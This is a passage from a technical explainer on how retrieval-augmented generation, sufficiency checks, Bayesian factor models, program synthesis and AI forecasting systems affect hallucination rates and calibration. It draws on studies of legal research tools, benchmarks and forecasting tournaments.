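3. It places these passages in the model's input, next to the question.
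4. The model writes an answer, usually with links to the passages that are supposed to support it.

Errors can occur at four points. The search can return a page about another Victoria Bridge. The page can be about the right bridge but give the wrong year. The model can misread a correct page, for example by mistaking the year construction began for the year the bridge opened. Or the model can answer from memory instead of using the page.

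In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial RAG tools for legal research, and their examples seem to include all four. The study's 2024 preprint describes a search error by LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, the tool offered a real case by a different judge. The search may have found it because the plaintiff was called William Luther.

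On abortion law, the same tool cited a valid case but relied on its outdated description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A tool from the rival service Westlaw misread its source. According to its answer, a court had recognized players' rights to things they created in the game *Second Life*, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.

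Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, may have made the fourth kind of error. It answered that the legal standard from *Casey* still applied, although all three articles it cited discussed that decision's reversal. The model had probably learned from decades of text in which the standard was law. Outsiders can't confirm which kind of error it made, because the tool lists the documents it retrieved but not the passages the model received.

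### Judging whether a passage can settle the question

A system can return "unknown" when a database lookup fails. But a document search nearly always returns something, so a RAG system needs another way to detect that it hasn't found the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, propose classifying the retrieved text as sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient, even if it looks relevant.

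In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. The text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

Checking whether retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question doesn't require the right answer, so a system can do it while serving users. The check can detect a failed search but not a false document. For example, a page that wrongly gives 1926 as the year the Victoria Bridge opened would pass because it contains a plausible answer.

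To automate the check, Joren and colleagues labeled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand and tested several methods against the labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of them. Searching the passage for the correct answer agreed with only 81%, and that method requires knowing the answer.

They then applied the Gemini check to standard question sets. The text was sufficient for 77.4% of questions in FreshQA, where people had chosen the web pages, but for only 44.6% in MuSiQue, where each answer combines two to four facts.

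### Answers that should have been refusals

The hand-labeled questions are the clearest evidence of how models respond to sufficient and insufficient text. The text was sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52, so a single answer changes the percentage for either group by about two points.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: withheld | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: withheld |
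|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Better search alone would not eliminate the errors, since most of these models answered more than a tenth of the questions wrongly even with sufficient text. With insufficient text, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly four times as often as it answered correctly.

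Retrieval also made models abstain less. Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions, GPT-4o 34.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100%. With documents, these rates fell to 52%, 31.2% and 18.6%. Much of this drop is intended, because a model should answer when the documents contain the answer. The drop is harmful only when the documents don't contain enough information to answer the question.

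The best evidence of that harm comes from *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two members of the team. It reports that Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% wrongly when given insufficient text. The second figure covers only the questions for which the search found too little information, and these may be harder.

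But the difference in difficulty can't explain the whole increase. Gemma's other results rule out HotpotQA, the third question set, as the source of the 66.1%. If the figures come from MuSiQue, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient text. If Gemma's errors without text were all on those questions, its error rate on them would have been 18%, so the true rate can't have been higher. For FreshQA, the same calculation gives at most 45%. Either way, insufficient text led Gemma to answer wrongly where it would otherwise have abstained.

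Retrieval does not increase every model's overall error rate. Without documents, Mistral 7B answered 63.6% of MuSiQue questions and 60.4% of HotpotQA questions wrongly. Retrieval reduced these rates to 59.4% and 44.2%. Misleading pages can add more errors when a model usually abstains than when it already guesses wrongly most of the time.

### Higher confidence from unhelpful pages

Joren and colleagues suggest that models abstain less because any supplied text makes them more confident. *NOVA* (2026) directly tested how extra text affects confidence by giving models a passage with the correct answer, either alone or with unhelpful passages. Both irrelevant passages and unhelpful passages on the right topic raised the models' average stated confidence and made their calibration worse.

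Passages that contradicted the correct one did the most damage. The models' confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, but it no longer tracked whether their answers were right. If one page gives 1962 for the bridge and another gives 1926, a model should become less sure of either year, but these results suggest that it may pick one and report its usual confidence.

*When to Trust* (2026) addresses overconfidence in systems that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. Its method treats bad facts and bad reasoning as separate sources of doubt, which a single confidence score does not. It uses counterfactual ("what if") prompts to expose both kinds of uncertainty, then re-scores the candidate answers. On two question sets, this consistently reduced overconfidence without reducing accuracy.

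### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Using a sufficiency check to abstain whenever the text is insufficient would discard many correct answers. On the larger question sets, the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly despite insufficient text. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the model took one fact from the text and recalled the rest. One question, for example, asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse but did not state that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

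Joren and colleagues therefore combine the check with the model's own confidence. A small statistical model, a logistic regression, learns from past answers to predict errors:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(a + b\,c + d\,s)$$

Here $c$ is the confidence, $s$ is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 otherwise, and the weights $a$, $b$ and $d$ come from training. As before, $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The system abstains when the predicted risk exceeds a limit the developer chooses.

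Suppose the weights are 2, −3 and −1, and the model is 70% confident that the bridge opened in 1962. The estimated risk of error is 25% if the text is sufficient and 48% if it is not. If the developer accepts risks of up to 40%, the system would answer only when the text is sufficient.

The researchers compared this with using confidence alone, at the same share of questions answered. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the HotpotQA questions, the accuracy of its answers rose by over 5 points, which means three or four fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemma's accuracy rose by over 10 points when the system answered only the questions it was most confident about. On MuSiQue, Gemma's accuracy did not improve, and the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so confidence alone probably predicted most of its errors.

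Training the answering model to abstain worked badly. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, including 400 questions with insufficient text for which the answer was "I don't know". On MuSiQue, its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%, and the share of questions it declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2%. Cohen and colleagues had more success when they gave "I don't know" as the answer to questions a model had answered wrongly. Choosing those questions by whether their text is sufficient may work less well because a model can often answer correctly from insufficient text.

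A system can also respond to insufficient text by searching again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one component checks a draft answer and the retrieved text against the question, lists what is missing, and requests another search. In one example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system searches again for "rashes".

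Google reports that this system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even when it had to choose the right collection of documents from four. Google ran the test itself. The figure doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals, so it can't show how the system behaves when the documents don't contain the answer and it should stop searching.

### Error rates in legal research tools

Lawyers need sources they can check, and companies had advertised RAG as a way to avoid or nearly eliminate hallucinations. To test such claims, Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the main evaluation. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every response by hand. A second grader independently reviewed 48 responses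 and agreed with 85.4% of the overall grades.

A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Responses that declined to answer or gave correct information without a source counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
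| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but for different reasons. Ask Practical Law AI searched only a collection of articles by the company's own lawyers and gave few complete answers. Excluding incomplete responses, it hallucinated in about 47% of its answers, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were much longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

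GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when given no documents, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). This suggests that retrieval helps, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which would have discouraged it from abstaining, and they did not give the commercial tools this instruction.

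Magesh and colleagues also compared the retrieved documents with the answers to find likely causes of the errors. The errors in one response could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated responses | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
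| The model reasoned wrongly from the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw hallucinated on 33% of questions, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of those hallucinations, or about 20% of all questions. That 20% is more than the total hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's searches often found relevant documents, so a better knowledge module would have prevented only some of its errors. Legal search can also require inference. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Practical Law retrieved material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. Finding the right sources required first inferring that the case was about negligence.

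The first version of the study compared Lexis+ AI only with Practical Law, and LawNext (2024), a legal technology news site, reported objections that the two were different kinds of product. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times, but granted it after they published their first results, and they then added the tool to the study. The questions were also deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't estimate how often lawyers would see errors in everyday use.

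### What a citation can show

A citation identifies a claim's source, so it can be accurate even when the claim is false, as with the page that gives 1926 as the bridge's opening year. A correct claim can also have a wrong citation, for example when a system answers 1962 from memory and links to a page about repairs that never mentions the opening.

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A working link shows that a document exists, but not that it supports the claim or is still valid law. In one response, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on unauthorized camping as current law and cited a case in which the state's Supreme Court had struck it down.

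Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer can expose an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the answer. They say one misleading citation serves only to give users a false impression of the answer's reliability. This is plausible, but they tested the tools and not the users, so the study doesn't measure how much a citation raises trust in a wrong answer.

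Missing citations can mislead too. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out citations to any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, some of the claims readers most need to check would have no source cited.

### Newer models with and without search

The legal tests took place in spring 2024, and LLRX (2026) advises caution in applying their results to current products. General-purpose models have also improved. Two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, show rates for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the older o3. The rates below assume that the bars follow the order of the legend.

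| Model | Search | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore (biographies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Search reduced errors for both models, most of all on biographies, which depend heavily on individual facts. But GPT-5 without search made fewer errors than o3 with search on all three tests. On these questions, the choice of model mattered at least as much as access to documents. The charts don't include refusals or stated confidence, so they can't show whether either model was better calibrated.

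Vectara, which sells RAG services, measures how often models hallucinate when they work from a supplied text. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives Vectara's rates as 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. A low rate shows that a model stays close to the supplied text, but not that the text is true or sufficient to answer a question.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported errors by earlier models. Choosing conversations this way can make a new model look better, and OpenAI doesn't separate answers that used search from those that didn't. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card doesn't always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations.

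OpenAI also gave models tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. Astra's lower rate is an improvement in admitting missing evidence, but a model can detect a broken tool more easily than a page that looks relevant but lacks the answer.

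## Systems whose inference stage returns a probability

A RAG system collects facts before it answers, but its language model writes the conclusion as text, usually without a probability. Two other kinds of system gather facts and then calculate how likely a conclusion is. In one, a language model writes an explicit probability model, and a standard algorithm uses it to calculate the probability. In the other, language models research a question about the future, and the system turns their estimates into a single forecast.

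In the first kind of system, the language model keeps its facts and supplies them on request, while a separate algorithm draws the conclusion. Engram and the Limited Memory models, described earlier, instead move facts out of the network's main weights and leave the reasoning to the network.

### Factors and a Bayesian calculation

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *BIRD* that language models are bad at stating exact probabilities but good at listing what a probability depends on. They asked OpenAI's o1 how likely it was that a charging station belonged at each of four sites. Twice, o1 gave the same probability to two sites with different conditions.

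Applied to the question of whether a bridge will need new cables before 2040, BIRD works as follows.

1. The language model sees only the general question, without any facts about this bridge. It writes ten sentences for each answer, describing circumstances that would make that answer more likely, and condenses them into factors with a few possible values each.
2. The model judges which answer each value supports, and BIRD drops any factor that makes no difference, such as the colour of the towers.
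3. The model rates up to 128 imaginary cases in which every factor has a value, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". BIRD converts these ratings to percentages, so "likely" becomes 80%. It then adjusts a probability for each factor value until its formula reproduces the ratings as closely as possible.
4. The model reads the facts about this bridge and decides which factor values they imply.
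5. The formula combines those values into a probability.

If $p_j$ is the probability of the outcome given factor $j$ alone, the formula is

$$P = \frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j + \prod_j (1-p_j)}$$

Suppose the model lists two factors, whether the bridge still has its original cables and how heavy the traffic is. Taken alone, original cables give a probability of 0.75, replaced cables 0.25, and heavy traffic 0.6. The calculation for a bridge with heavy traffic is as follows.

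| Cables | Calculation | Probability of needing new cables |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4) | 82% |
| Replaced | (0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4) | 33% |

If the facts provided don't include whether the city has replaced the cables, BIRD treats both possibilities as equally likely and averages their probabilities, 82% and 33%, to get 58%. An undivided model might also report 58%, but BIRD's calculation shows that the figure is close to even because this fact is missing, so it is the fact to look up. Feng and colleagues use the same idea to generate follow-up questions. In 250 cases, human raters preferred BIRD's question 52.8% of the time and a question the language model wrote directly 32.8% of the time.

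BIRD handles uncertainty less well when a fact is available. Once the language model classifies a text as implying original cables, BIRD gives that value a probability of 1. If the text is only 90% reliable, the forecast should be 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.77, but BIRD still returns 0.82. The same overconfidence occurs when a knowledge module passes on its facts as plain text. A developer could put the 0.9 into BIRD's existing equations without redesigning the system, but the language model would still have to supply a calibrated value.

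The formula also assumes that the factors are independent and that the outcome has a 50% chance before any facts are known. If the model listed "old cables" and "corroded cables" as separate factors worth 0.75 each, together they would give 90%, even if the corrosion were a result of age. MYCIN's certainty factors had the same weakness. BIRD's third step can partly correct for such overlap. If the model rates a bridge with old and corroded cables as "likely" (80%), the fitting can lower each factor to about 0.67, which gives 80%. But this works only if the language model's ratings reflect the overlap.

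### Agreement with human judgments

To test BIRD, Feng and colleagues showed annotators pairs of conditions that supported the same outcome and asked which condition supported it more strongly, or whether they were equal. They kept 350 pairs on which the annotators agreed well enough. BIRD and the language models then gave each condition a probability without seeing the other, and the researchers checked whether the probabilities ranked the conditions as the annotators had.

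The overall F1 score below should equal the share of pairs where a system's answer matched the human answer, since each pair has exactly one right label.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning before stating a probability | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning before stating a probability | 30.9% |
| GPT-4, shown both conditions and asked to choose | 54.0% |
| BIRD with Llama 3.1, starting probabilities only | 56.8% |
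| BIRD with Llama 3.1, fitted probabilities | 58.8% |
| BIRD with Llama 2 70B, fitted probabilities | 59.2% |

BIRD agreed with people about twice as often as direct prompting did. Part of the gap probably arose because the directly prompted models often gave both conditions the same round number, as o1 did with the charging stations. People called the two conditions equal in only 12.3% of pairs, so picking one at random would have matched their judgments about 44% of the time, well above what these models scored. GPT-4 came within five points of BIRD when it saw both conditions together, so it could evidently tell them apart, though the probabilities it stated rarely reflected the difference.

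The fitting in the third step added only two points over a version of BIRD that used 75% for any value that supported the outcome, 50% for a neutral one and 25% for one that counted against it. Most of the benefit therefore came from listing the factors and checking which ones applied.

This test measures whether BIRD puts probabilities in the right order, not whether they are calibrated. A system that assigned the two conditions probabilities of 99% and 98% would earn full credit even if both outcomes were unlikely. Feng and colleagues had tried asking people for absolute probabilities, but seven annotators couldn't reach a consensus.

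They also used BIRD to choose the likelier of two outcomes on three sets of reasoning problems. With Llama 3.1, it beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning by 1.5 to 1.7 points on each set. With Llama 2, it did better than step-by-step reasoning on one set and worse on the other two, by up to 4.8 points. These comparisons leave out cases in which the facts matched none of BIRD's factors and it returned "unknown". Feng and colleagues suggest passing such cases to an ordinary language model, but those answers would not come from BIRD's explicit calculation.

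### A program for each situation

BIRD's formula has the same shape for every question, but real situations often have more structure, such as an injury that affects only later matches. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a Model Synthesis Architecture, in which a language model writes a small program for each situation. The researchers wanted to explain how people reason about unfamiliar situations, so they compared the system's answers with human judgments.

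The language model first translates the observations and questions into code. It then writes out relevant background knowledge in plain language, lists which quantities depend on which, and turns this into a program that generates random versions of the situation. A standard method called rejection sampling runs the program many times, discards every run that conflicts with the observations, and counts outcomes among the rest.

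For the bridge, a program might draw the life of the cables from a bell curve with an average of 70 years and a standard deviation of 10. The bridge opened in 1962 and still has its original cables in 2026, at age 64. The cables wear out before then in about 274 of 1,000 runs, so the method discards those runs. They wear out before 2040 in about 514 of the remaining 726, which gives a probability of 71%.

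Wong and colleagues tested the design in three experiments, using short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. A typical story gives the results of several matches between changing teams and is followed by questions about how strong each athlete is, how much effort an athlete made in one match, and who would win a new match.

| Experiment | What the story explained | Stories | People judging |
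|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How strength, effort and results depend on each other | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | Which quantities matter, but not how they interact | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | As in 2, with a new detail written by another participant, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle | 9 | 20 |

In all three experiments, the programs' answers were about as close to the human answers as one half of the participants' answers were to the other half's. The programs generally matched people better than the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, did when it answered directly or reasoned in text first. Their advantage was largest in the third experiment, where the new details required new parts in the program. In the biathlon stories, the programs and the model alone did about equally well.

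The language model on its own seemed to give surprising results too much weight. In one canoe story, an athlete usually lost but won once. People judged her weaker than average, while the language model rated her as particularly strong. A program weighs the single win against all the other results, because every run has to be consistent with all of them at once.

Agreement with people doesn't show that the answers were accurate, because the athletes were fictional and had no true strengths to check against. The human answers also varied a lot. Wong and colleagues did not test newer reasoning models, which they expect to give better direct answers but also to write better programs.

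### Exact arithmetic on a badly chosen model

The main objection to both designs is that an exact calculation is only as accurate as the model it uses. In the bridge program, someone had to choose a standard deviation for cable life. The algorithm returns 71% with a standard deviation of 10 years and 44% with 20 years. Both answers follow correctly from their assumptions, but neither shows the user that it depends on a guess.

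Wong and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own programs. Some programs didn't average the rowers' speeds, although the background text called for it. Others got the order of events wrong, so a pulled shoulder didn't properly limit an athlete in later matches. The researchers fixed this by supplying code for "before" and "after". The language model also made up the numbers in the programs. One program multiplied an athlete's strength by 1.3 after an energy drink, and another multiplied it by 0.7 after a shoulder injury.

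Both groups have partial answers. BIRD's two-stage method of finding factors raised accuracy by about 4 points over asking for a list directly, which suggests that the method misses fewer factors. Users can also add missing factors they notice and replace probabilities they disagree with. Wong and colleagues generate eight versions of the background knowledge and keep the one that a language model rates highest. However, the finished program only has to run and return an answer, which a program with the wrong standard deviation would also do.

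They suggest that future versions could revise their programs after feedback or consider several programs at once, which is close to the aim of the Bayesian predictor proposed by the research organization LawZero. If the two bridge programs seemed equally plausible, averaging them would give 58%. That figure would reflect some of the doubt about which program is right, as well as the doubt about the cables, but it would cover only the programs the language model had written.

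The most convincing reply is that people can inspect the mistakes. An engineer can see the 10 in the program and object to it, whereas an ordinary model's reasoning text may not show what determined its answer. This helps expert users who read the program, but someone who sees only "71%" may trust it more than a vague "probably" without having a better reason to.

### Search, independent forecasts and correction

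Forecasting systems don't need to write down a probability model in advance, and they are easier to check because their forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater.

It answers yes-or-no questions about the future in four stages.

1. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately. Each one decides what to search for, reads the results and searches again if necessary.
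2. Each copy gives a probability and its reasons, and the system averages the ten probabilities.
3. A supervisor, which is another language model, looks for disagreements among the ten, such as conflicting figures for how often similar events happen. It runs new searches to settle them and proposes a revised forecast. The system uses this only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the change, and otherwise keeps the average.
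4. A statistical correction moves the result away from 50%.

The first two stages don't cleanly separate knowledge from inference, because each copy searches for facts, adds what it remembers and reasons about both in the same text. The only calculations done outside the language model are the averaging and the final correction.

Alur and colleagues tested the system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They report Brier scores, for which lower is better.

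| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| General public, median forecast | 0.1451 |
| Average, no search | 0.1230 |
| One forecast, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average, with three searches planned in advance | 0.1174 |
| Average, with repeated searches | 0.1140 |
| Average with repeated searches, plus supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 0.1110 |
| Average with repeated searches, plus statistical correction | 0.1076 |
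| Complete system | 0.1076 |

Search improved the score most, by 0.0090. The statistical correction improved it by 0.0064, and averaging ten forecasts instead of using one improved it by 0.0042. The complete system scored slightly better than the superforecasters, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

The supervisor's contribution is doubtful. It improved the plain average by only 0.0015, less than the difference between the two scores the report gives for a single forecast (0.1182 and 0.1199). The complete system also scores exactly the same as the corrected average, so either the supervisor added nothing once the correction was in place, or one of these figures describes a different set-up.

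Other ways of letting a language model combine the ten forecasts were worse than averaging. A supervisor that weighed them without searching scored 0.1168, and one that picked the best of the ten scored 0.1191. Alur and colleagues say that language models give too much weight to unusual opinions. The supervisor improved on the average only when it could search for more evidence.

### Confident errors without search

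When a forecasting system is tested on past events, its search engine may return an article written after the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked information in this way. Removing every result that an automated checker flagged changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

They also tested the system on prediction markets that were still open in August 2025, where no such leak was possible. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed.

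| Forecast | Brier score on the 64 closed markets |
|---|---|
| System with search | 0.1002 |
| Market price | 0.1111 |
| System without search | 0.3609 |

Without search, the system scored 0.36, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. A forecaster who was always certain would score 0.36 by being wrong in 36% of cases. The system must therefore have been confident in many false predictions. This is the clearest evidence in the report that supplying current facts reduced confident errors. If the statistical correction was switched on, it would have made those errors worse by pushing the predictions further from 50%.

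Search probably mattered so much more here than on ForecastBench because the model's knowledge was more out of date. The training data of o3, which Alur and colleagues found to be the best base model, end in May 2024, about two months before the earliest outcomes in the ForecastBench questions but more than a year before the market test. The sample of 64 is small, though, and cannot show that the system beats the market.

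On a larger set of 1,610 questions from markets that closed in spring 2025, the market price scored 0.1106 and the system scored 0.1258, where lower is better. A mixture of about two thirds market price and one third system forecast scored 0.106. The system's forecasts therefore contained some useful information that the price lacked, even though they were less accurate overall.

### Statistical recalibration

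The correction in the last stage is a form of Platt scaling. It works on odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen. In general, Platt scaling changes a forecast $p$ into $\hat p$ using two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The AIA Forecaster sets $a$ to 0 and $b$ to √3, or about 1.73, a value from earlier research. These settings leave a forecast of 50% unchanged, but raise 60% to 67% and 80% to 92%. Alur and colleagues make this adjustment because their language models hedged, often assigning about 60% to events that should have been given 85%. The models may have hedged because training on human feedback rewards caution.

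There is also a statistical reason to move an average away from 50%. If two forecasters start from even odds and each has a separate piece of evidence that justifies 60%, the two pieces together justify 69%, by the same formula that BIRD uses, but the average of their forecasts is still 60%. Ten such pieces would justify 98%. The ten copies in the AIA Forecaster read much of the same news, so their evidence overlaps and a smaller correction is appropriate.

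The researchers compared the fixed correction with corrections they fitted to data. All of these results start from an average that scored 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on ForecastBench | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression (learns a rising curve from the data) | not tested | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | not tested | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

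Every correction helped, but Platt scaling helped only about half as much when its settings came from another benchmark. Damani and colleagues' calibration training had a similar limit.

Platt scaling with a positive $b$ never changes the order of the forecasts, so it leaves AUROC unchanged and can't identify which forecasts are wrong. It also makes individual mistakes larger. If the system gives a 40% chance to an event that then happens, the correction lowers the forecast to 33% and raises the squared error from 0.36 to 0.45. Moving 60% to 67% improves the average score only if events with a 60% forecast happen more than about 63% of the time.

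The same correction would therefore hurt on questions where a model is overconfident. The model in the first section's example, which gave 90% confidence to every answer and was right 70% of the time, would have its confidence raised to 98%. Its Brier score would worsen from 0.25 to 0.29.

Current models also differ in the direction of their errors. *rTaste* (2026) tested AI agents that designed early-stage research experiments and forecast the results. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 gave probabilities that were higher than the events' actual frequency, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were lower. Stretching forecasts away from 50% wouldn't correct a general tendency to expect success, because that correction requires a negative $a$ instead of 0. A developer would have to measure the error again for each new model and each kind of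 question.

### Forecasting systems and people in 2026

The Bridgewater researchers tested their own system, but later results from others suggest a similar conclusion. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, found that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters on that benchmark. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

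The best human forecasters therefore no longer have a clear lead on questions of this kind, but it is harder to say that they have fallen behind. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that parity in the July analysis means "statistically indistinguishable", and compares tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has no obvious reason to play down their success. He adds that the systems sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their reasoning.

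Most of the leading systems are specialized systems that add research tools and other steps to general language models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. If so, much of the progress comes from better language models, and less from how a system divides the work.

Conditional questions are a greater weakness. They ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. No one had yet measured the current gap.

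An inference module depends on this ability. To allow for doubt about the bridge's records, it needs one probability of new cables if the records are right and another if they are wrong. A system can be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still get these two probabilities wrong. Forecasting tournaments also favour questions that resolve within months, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of a forecast for 2040.

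### Predicting experiments with the facts supplied

Search clearly helped the AIA Forecaster, but a news article can nearly answer a question about next month's events. A better test of inference would supply relevant facts that don't include the answer. *SciPredict* (2026) does this with experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. It contains 405 tasks from papers that appeared after March 2025, so most of the models tested were unlikely to have seen the results in training.

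For each task, specialists describe the experiment without its result and separately write the background knowledge that would help someone work it out. The model then predicts the result, with or without this background, by choosing from a list, writing a free answer or giving a number. It also rates its confidence from 1 to 5.

Scale AI reports that background knowledge from the specialists often raised accuracy substantially. When models wrote their own, accuracy often fell. The priming that Gekhman and colleagues observed can't help here because the result of a new experiment isn't stored in the model's weights. Any false statement in the extra text can also introduce errors into the model's reasoning.

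This supports using a separate source of facts, although it probably exaggerates the benefit. The specialists knew how each experiment had turned out and chose background facts that would help to deduce the result, so their choice was itself a hint. A search system would have no access to the outcome, so it would also return facts that suggest the wrong result.

Even with this help, the facts were far from enough to make the models accurate. Gemini 3 Pro Preview has the highest score on the public leaderboard, 25.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 23.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 20.6%. It is unclear from the leaderboard whether the models were given the background for these scores. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the best current results may be higher.

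Supplying the facts did even less for the models' confidence, which frequently stayed the same when the background raised their accuracy. This can make calibration look better by accident. If a model stays 60% confident while its accuracy rises from 15% to 25%, its calibration gap shrinks from 45 points to 35. A user who saw only the confidence couldn't tell whether the model had received the facts it needed. The models' ratings of a task's difficulty, and of whether anyone could predict the result without doing the experiment, were also unreliable guides to their accuracy.

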